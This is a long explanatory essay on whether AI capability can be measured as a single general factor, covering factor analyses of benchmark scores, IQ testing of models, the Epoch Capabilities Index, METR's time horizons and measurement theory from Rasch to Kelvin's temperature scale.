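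David Deutsch cares about the story of why a thinker chose a problem as much as he cares about the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions. A model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist told it to would not have chosen its own motivation, which is the part he cares about most.

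In another conversation that month, reported in Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, he gave a different answer. He said the sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine, and that a program built to have that property would then be an AGI. The second answer follows better from his philosophy, because it requires an explanation, while the first requires only an impressive performance. It is also much harder to satisfy, since nobody has such a theory of human intelligence, though he has no doubt that humans are intelligent.

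Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and be poor at everything else. This objection carries weight if AGI is defined by the range of tasks it can do. Deutsch can answer that a mind able to create one deep explanation can create others, but Fable 5's uneven record gives some reason to doubt that.

A mind's account of how it reached a conclusion is also weak evidence of how it did so. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. A language model has been trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of their discoveries and could write a plausible one of its own, true or not.

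The physics would take longest to judge. A proof settles a question in mathematics, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did in November 2026, but a physicist's article in Science 2.0, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), insists that a theory about nature has to survive experiment. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity and no experiment to choose between them. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested its prediction about starlight during an eclipse in 1919. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach, so GPT-8 might explain how it arrived at its theory decades before anybody knew whether the theory was true.

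## One factor in the scores of AI models, 2023 to 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems or programming exercises. A computer can mark one in hours, whereas physicists might need decades to judge a machine's theory of quantum gravity. Developers publish results on many benchmarks with each new model, and by 2023 there were enough models for researchers to look for a common factor in their scores, as Spearman had done with schoolboys.

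Models take the place of boys, and benchmarks the place of school subjects. Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a general factor in the correlations between the columns. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. Researchers can find a pattern in the scores without assuming that a model thinks like a person.

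### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56, but a method that balances fit against simplicity selected three factors rather than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variation respectively.

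The language-modelling factor came mainly from tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text, and its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict text worse (−0.50). This is a problem for the view that intelligence is prediction. Huang and colleagues pointed out that such training changes what a model predicts, which partly answers the problem.

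Twenty-nine AI models are a very small sample for 27 tasks. The statistical model scored 0.70 on a standard measure of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. Seventeen of the 29 AI models came from just two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and several of those were larger and smaller versions of the same design.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 publicly available models, removed near-copies and kept 591. The correlations between scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation.

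Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, but that structure didn't fit the data. The only narrower factor they found combined reading with specialist knowledge.

They suggest several reasons why the general factor was stronger in the models than in people. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, and machines don't get tired, so the scores contain little measurement error. But the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. The battery also had no spatial tests, and a narrow battery tends to inflate the general factor.

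Ilić and Gignac named the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. A student who has memorised past exam papers can get the same mark as one who can solve new problems, and it is hard to know which questions are new to a model that has trained on much of the internet. Ilić and Gignac also treat general intelligence as a pattern of positive correlations, not a level of ability. A group of very weak models could therefore show general intelligence in their sense, which is far from what most people mean by AGI.

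### From half the variation to three quarters

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and a comparison with random data did not support a second. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest component accounted for almost 70 per cent of the variation in a different dataset, but up to three components exceeded what random data would produce.

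Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, gives a lower figure of about half. Its benchmarks included operating a computer, understanding video and running a factory in a game, so they probably had less in common than ten tests made up mostly of written questions. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

Epoch AI found another component, of borderline statistical significance, which became known as "Claudiness". It gave high weight to tests in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The researcher couldn't see what these had in common until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

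### Two unrelated skills that grow together

A general factor can appear even if the skills have nothing to do with one another. In the invented example below, each pair of numbers gives a model's scores in translation and arithmetic. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Size | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
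| 10 billion | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 100 billion | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

The correlation between translation and arithmetic skill is exactly zero among models of the same size, so how well one of them translates doesn't help predict how well it does arithmetic. Across all twelve models the correlation is 0.91, because both skills improve with size, and the first principal component captures 96 per cent of the variation.

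Spearman had adjusted his boys' class rankings for age to avoid a similar problem. Kearns (2025) tried to adjust for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Size accounted for about 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size.

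The alternative, called the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It converts each score to a scale that allows for guessing and for the limit at 100 per cent. On this scale, for a task with two possible answers, where guessing earns 50 per cent, going from 75 to 90 counts as much as going from 90 to 97. It also includes an AI model's size as an influence on each ability, which equals a remainder plus a multiple of the logarithm of size. The scores depend on these abilities and on errors specific to each task.

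The dominant factor then disappears. Two large factors replace it, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation, and a smaller third factor accounts for 14 per cent. One of the large factors matters most for counting and reading simple formulas, and the other for sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third factor matters most for tasks with many steps.

But the split came almost entirely from converting the scores, not from including size. Kearns also fitted a version with the converted scores and no information about size, and its three main factors still accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The factor model also allows its factors to correlate, so a general factor could reappear above them, as it did above Thurstone's primary abilities.

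Kearns also ran a simpler and more informative check in the same thesis, removing from each score the part that size could predict and recalculating the correlations. This would reduce the correlation in the invented example from 0.91 to zero, but in the real data the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component still accounted for about half of the variation. For a task left out of the analysis, predictions from size alone had about three times the average squared error of predictions from the structured model's abilities. So size explains part of the general factor, but among models of similar size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on many others.

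This check has weaknesses too. It adjusts for the number of parameters but not for the amount or quality of training data, which differs between models. Kearns also kept the kind of near-identical models that Ilić and Gignac had removed, and thousands of related models are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent ones.

Whether to subtract the effect of model size from the scores depends on the question. Larger models tend to perform better, so someone choosing between two models should leave it in. Someone asking whether machines have one ability or many needs to subtract it, because differences in size can make two unrelated skills look like one.

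### The rise and fall of a first component

Release date causes the same problem as size. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks give, and it was nearly as high across subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79). These correlations may partly reflect release date rather than a single factor. Epoch AI warns that one of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

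In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove this effect. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. After he subtracted the improvement that each model's release date would predict, the first component still accounted for 77 per cent. He also divided the models into periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

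| Period | Number of models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all took the same approach until early 2024, training larger networks on more data, and then began to specialise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period.

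The figure of 64 per cent is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. In his tests on seven models, he shuffled the scores at random to remove any real relation between the benchmarks, and the first component still reached 64 per cent or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, unrelated scores would reach that figure more often.

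He has better evidence for a smaller fall. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Specialisation may be the reason, but so may the rise in average scores, from 59 to 80 per cent between the same periods. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and the small differences that remain are a weaker measure of ability.

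Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But much of this negative correlation results from removing the component. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in it, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks must then be below zero on others. If the remainders vary by the same amount on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off.

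The exceptions were hard mathematics and graduate-level science, which still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, which still correlated at 0.53. This suggests two clusters beneath the general factor, much like the broad abilities beneath g in people, although 19 models are too few to be confident.

### A deep ability or many separate purchases

Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for all of that work at once, and the scores still rise together.

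The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict the same correlations. AI's history has examples of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, and then beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The evidence is weak because a deep general ability could coexist with narrower ones, the way human g does in Carroll's hierarchy. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one kind of training improved everything.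 But they might be buying it because practice in one industry helps in others.

If models' scores on an unusual new benchmark that no developer had prepared for still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But it is hard to tell what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

The answer matters for forecasts. In a deep world, a breakthrough in one area should bring progress in areas nobody worked on. In a contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement, so general progress would continue only as long as the funding lasted.

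### People and machines on the same tests

These factor analyses included only machines. One way to compare machines with people is to give chatbots an IQ test. Early chatbots mostly scored near the human average on the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, and on similar questions kept offline. Later models often scored in the top tenth of people, or an IQ of about 119 or more.

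Keeping the questions offline reduces the risk that a model has seen them, but the model's score is still hard to interpret. An IQ is a rank among people, so a machine's IQ is only the rank of a person with the same number of correct answers. A person who ranks high would probably do well on other mental tests too, but a machine with the same score may have very different strengths and weaknesses.

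Haznitrama and colleagues gave three tests that psychologists use to ten models from 2025 and small groups of people. On multiple-choice questions from a version of Raven's matrices written in symbols, people averaged 43 per cent and GPT-5 scored 54 per cent. People averaged 81 per cent on the usual picture version, while models generally did worse with pictures than with text. Changing the format could therefore change whether people or models looked more intelligent.

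In another test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen a box without reason. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version because they struggled to use the information in front of them.

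For eight of the ten models, the difficulty of the different test versions was weakly or even negatively related to their difficulty for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched one another. The models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices also had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, despite the test's reputation as a measure of g in people. Ten models and about as many people are too few for precise figures, and newer models may do better, but the results are a good reason not to treat a machine's IQ like a person's.

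### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, scores each out of ten and adds the scores, so that a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
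|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website of *A Definition of AGI* calls this profile "jagged". The total of 57 doesn't describe current models, because OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-5.

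The equal weights drew immediate criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories. It would still earn nine points for speed. Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) focuses on the averaging, which lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores would prevent this, but it would give GPT-5 a total of zero, the same as GPT-4, despite its progress in other abilities.

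Hendrycks and colleagues can defend equal weights as a simple way to reward breadth, but they have less support for their choice of abilities. Psychologists derived those categories by studying which scores rise and fall together in people, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit four of them to language models. The list is a reasonable account of what an educated adult can do, but the total scores a model on abilities chosen to describe people and may not measure any single property of the model.

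### Abilities that factor analysis can't see

The row for storing memories also shows a limit of factor analysis. Both models score zero, so no factor could represent this ability, though it may be one of the most important differences between these models and people. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method called AI evaluation with Demand Levels, argues more generally that an ability won't appear as a factor if nearly all models of a generation have it or nearly all lack it. Each new generation of models can change which abilities vary, whereas human populations change slowly.

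ADeLe therefore measures abilities that are defined in advance. It has 18 scales, for abilities such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of different sciences, each with written criteria for how much of the ability a question requires. Researchers use the criteria to rate thousands of questions, then measure how a model's success rate falls as the requirement rises. A model that usually succeeds at level 3 and usually fails at level 5 has an ability of about 4 on that scale. This score doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

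These profiles can predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of a correct answer 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This held even for kinds of task that were new to it. The study covered 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

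The ratings also raise doubts about the benchmarks behind the factor studies. The ADeLe team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with the abilities that the questions demanded by ADeLe's criteria. For nine of the benchmarks, the two did not overlap. If a test of reasoning also demands a lot of knowledge, it will correlate with tests of knowledge even if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. But ADeLe's 18 scales also had to be chosen, and the team deliberately gives no total score.

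### Why one index can't give both orders

Epoch AI combines each model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of August 2026, researchers fitted an extended version that had four abilities instead of one and covered groups of people as well as models, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that best represented them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as Chollet's grids), scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent on long tasks, and older question-answering tests.

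The leading models scored higher than every human group in science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 95 per cent, experts 81, and skilled people without the relevant training 22, which is slightly below chance. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed the average person but were still behind the expert groups. On long tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist.

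An index with one ability can't reproduce this. In such an index, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = F(a × (ability − difficulty))

where F is a curve that rises from the level of guessing towards full marks, and a is a positive number for each benchmark. Changing the difficulty makes a benchmark harder or easier for everybody. Whoever has the higher ability therefore has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If an expert is above a model on the index, the index predicts that the expert will also win in science. If the model is above the expert, it should also win at puzzles. Either way, one of the two predictions is wrong.

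The conflict disappears with two abilities. Suppose a person has an ability of 2 for puzzles and −1 for science, and an AI model has 0 and 2. Under a standard S-shaped curve with no guessing, the person scores 88 per cent on a puzzle test and the model scores 50. On a science test, the person scores 27 per cent and the model scores 88.

The four-ability version also predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single index did. The exact positions of the human groups are uncertain, because only 6 per cent of the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score and the researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently and left the leading models below the average person in abstract puzzles. The fit also predates the high ARC-AGI-3 scores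 of September, so models may since have overtaken more of the human groups.

The same researchers had avoided the conflict in their own single index by dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the grid puzzles. That index can rank people and machines together, but only on tests that leave out much of what people do better.

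## Whether capability scales have equal units, 2025 and 2026

Leaving out awkward benchmarks can give an index a consistent order, but it doesn't make the steps between its points equal. Joel Michell objects that psychologists assume mental abilities are quantities without testing the assumption, and his objection applies to such an index too. One can test whether length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end and comparing them with a third, but one can't combine two people's reasoning that way. Michell partly blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers to things according to a rule, which makes almost any way of scoring a test count as measurement.

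### A test that uses only order

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test whether a scale has equal steps without laying units end to end. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, requires a result that depends on two factors, such as a success rate that depends on the test taker's ability and the test's difficulty. Suppose three people take three tests.

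| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Bob | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Carol | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Carol beats Bob and Bob beats Ann on every test, so their order is clear. The steps between them can be compared with the steps between tests. Moving Ann from the hard test to the medium one raises the result to 40 per cent, while replacing her with Bob on the hard test raises it only to 30. The step from hard to medium is therefore larger than the step from Ann to Bob. Moving Bob from the medium test to the easy one gives 80 per cent, while replacing him with Carol on the medium test gives 70. The step from medium to easy is therefore larger than the step from Bob to Carol.

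If these steps add up, the step from hard to easy must be larger than the step from Ann to Carol, so Ann should score higher on the easy test than Carol does on the hard one. But Ann scores 50 and Carol scores 60, so no choice of units for ability and difficulty can make the steps add up. Rescaling the percentages can't help, because the argument uses only which of two results is higher. If Carol had scored 45 on the hard test, the table would have passed this check.

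If a large table of scores passed every check of this kind, ability could be measured on an interval scale. Psychologists have rarely run the checks, partly because random errors in real scores can make a table fail.

Many of them rely instead on a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

log(odds of a correct answer) = ability − difficulty

One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. It would raise a 27 per cent chance on one question to 50 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance on another to 73 per cent. Users of the model reply to Michell that a test that fits it meets his criterion, because the success rates depend only on ability minus difficulty.

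The reply has some force, but test makers often get a good fit by dropping the questions that don't fit. Michell also noticed that if nobody ever slipped up or guessed luckily, each person would pass every question up to some level of difficulty and fail every harder one. Such results would give only an order, so the equal units come from the randomness of slips and lucky guesses. Lewis (2026) partly answers this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that a person's chance of passing can carry real information about how far a question lies from their level, provided that the randomness isn't just noise.

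Even a perfect fit would measure only success at the questions. If one pupil answers six out of ten mathematics questions correctly and another answers four, their odds of success are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. This makes the first pupil 2.25 times as strong at answering such questions, but few people would call that pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

### The curve behind Epoch's index

The single-ability formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index is Rasch's equation with a slope for each benchmark. Epoch uses this S-shaped curve:

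expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is capability, D is difficulty and a is the slope. On a benchmark of slope 1, two models that score 27 and 88 per cent are 3 units apart in capability, because the first is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 2 units above it. On a benchmark of slope 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 41 benchmarks. It can link the benchmarks because many models took several of them. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This scale is arbitrary, and an early version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, so ratios between index values are meaningless.

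The intervals between models depend on the assumed curve. On Epoch's curve, rising from 88 to 98 per cent on a benchmark is as large a step as rising from 50 to 88. On a straight line, where every percentage point counts equally, it would be about a quarter as large. Epoch tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100, and Lewis reports that it accounted for 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 for the usual curve, so the data don't show which is right. Lewis grants that the broad trend would be much the same with either curve. Epoch's assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape matters more, because if each could have its own, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

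Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Epoch later found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. In September, Epoch had estimated that scores had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, a gain of about 19 points a year.

### Difficulty measured in human hours

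METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a familiar unit, time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. How long the model itself takes doesn't affect the measure.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for METR's earlier set of 228 software tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each task against the clock, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's value. AI models then attempted the tasks several times each, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

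log(odds of success) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a horizon of one hour succeeds at two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks. Apart from the slope, this is Rasch's equation with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

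The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on new, harder tasks, by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. At the newer rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, rather than about 3.3-fold.

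### From 293 minutes to 719

Time has equal units and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another. Lewis asks whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to horizon, that one update added more capability (426 minutes) than all earlier work on AI (293 minutes).

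On a logarithmic scale, the same update is about 1.3 doublings. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 6.2 doublings, nearly five times as large as the update.

The figure of 719 minutes is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the update would have added only a few minutes. But the puzzle doesn't depend on these two models, because anything that doubles at regular intervals adds as much in each interval as in all the time before it.

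Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may arise mostly because the time a person needs grows enormously as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student answers a multiplication question in a second and may need weeks for a problem far beyond their level, yet few people would say the student's ability has to grow a millionfold to close that gap. Studies of test taking also find that less able people tend to take some multiple of the time that more able people take. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's code, so a "ten-hour task" could have been a one-hour task with different testers.

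The two best-known charts of AI progress, Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon, nearly coincide when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. A trend of 14 points a year would then be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. One commenter on Lewis's essay objected that the straight line and the exponential curve therefore express the same progress in different units. Lewis agrees about the data, but the data can't show whether capability itself grows linearly, like the points, or exponentially, like the hours.

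Lewis doubts that intelligence grows exactly in line with either vocabulary size or its logarithm. Learning a thousand more words matters much more to someone who knows two thousand than to someone who knows thirty thousand, but a given proportional increase, whether a thousandth or a doubling, doesn't produce a fixed gain in intelligence either. He admits that intuition could be a bad guide, since people hear and see on a roughly logarithmic scale and may judge ability the same way.

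### Doublings that differ in size

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for a machine. They allowed the relation to curve and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a machine's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

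Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, as Rasch's followers do. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure ability at METR's tasks better than it measures time.

Their data also bear on Michell's worry about randomness. If a model's runs at the same task were independent and succeeded with the probability METR's curve implies, all of them should have had the same result in about 60 per cent of cases, but they did in 83 per cent. Much of the apparent randomness in the fitted curve must come from how well particular tasks suit particular models, which can't be represented by one ability value per model and one difficulty value per task.

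An hour of software work isn't equivalent to an hour of other work, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of two or three hours, not 27. The success rate varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for some kinds of programming. METR has also begun to include tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

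### Better models or sharper tests

Epoch's index and METR's horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Lewis points out that the benchmarks changed too, with many new ones testing mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the new models' strengths. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

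A steeper slope turns a small improvement into a larger rise in score. A model half a unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 62 per cent if the slope is 1 and 73 per cent if it is 2. An analyst who assumed a slope of 1 for both would infer from the second score that the model was a whole unit above the difficulty. Epoch estimates each slope separately, which corrects for this as long as all the benchmarks follow the same kind of curve.

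METR's earlier tasks came mostly from a set of very short ones and a set of longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point when models move from the first set to the second. Fitting a single curve across both sets can give odd results. If Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its horizon would be about a quarter lower, because the fitted curve would be steeper. *How to game the METR plot* describes another case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed everything in the next range, where it had only six attempts.

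Lewis calls his explanation of the 2024 acceleration far from conclusive. The same slopes would appear if the benchmarks had become steeper and Epoch's method had accounted for this correctly. Epoch also found the acceleration in METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark. Lewis answers that the first two share the suspected flaw.

METR's trend has held up well under other checks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every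 horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task difficulty would, and that could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more able people.

A commenter who asked Lewis for a decisive test suggested refitting the index with different curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expected the acceleration to survive the refitting and to weaken only slightly on the older benchmarks, but said he wouldn't take that as proof. His expectation is a substantial concession, because it makes a real acceleration in 2024 more likely than not, at least in models' ability to answer benchmark questions.

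Equal units also matter for a more recent claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and describes the speed-up in terms of Epoch's index. On that index, "twice as fast" assumes that a point in 2026 represents as much progress as a point in 2024. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell how far METR's conclusion depends on that assumption.

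Epoch AI defends the index as linear "in theory", meaning that a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. METR has repeatedly warned against using its time horizons to predict which jobs AI can do. Another commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Lewis prefers economic figures because money has units that people care about directly. The commenter liked the idea but noted that, if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

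### What thermometers had

People could also rank temperatures before they could measure them. They could tell which of two baths was hotter long before they could say by how much. Early thermometers didn't settle which temperature intervals were equal, because liquids expand differently. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at 0 and 100 degrees, the alcohol one reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. The intervals from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 on the mercury scale are therefore unequal on the alcohol scale.

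In the mid-nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on the choice of thermometer. If an ideal engine takes 400 joules of heat from a hot body and passes 300 to a cold one, their absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever liquid or gas the engine contains.

Lewis thinks something similar could happen with AI. Predictive loss falls fairly regularly as developers use more computing power, and researchers can test a machine thousands of times without tiring it. But mercury and alcohol expand in nearly the same way, while the candidate measures of AI differ as much as a straight line and an exponential curve. AI also has few fixed points like freezing and boiling. A commenter on the essay adds that even Kelvin's scale isn't the only reasonable one, since for some purposes going from 10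 to 100 kelvins is as large a step as going from 100 to 1,000. Physicists still have a reason to prefer kelvins, because many of their laws take a simple form in them, but nobody has found a law of intelligence that would favour index points over hours.

### Claims that an order can support

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends treating mixed collections of benchmarks as loose orderings and no longer describing how far a model has progressed toward AGI. Many useful claims can still be made within those limits.

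| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This year's best model is more capable than last year's | An order |
| One developer is five months behind another | An order and a calendar |
| The time horizon has doubled | Human times for a fixed set of tasks |
| Progress in capability has sped up or hit a wall | Equal steps |
| One model is twice as capable as another | Equal steps and a true zero |

The second claim compares dates, not scores. If a developer reaches in December the level its rival reached in July, it is five months behind on any scale that ranks capability levels in the same order.

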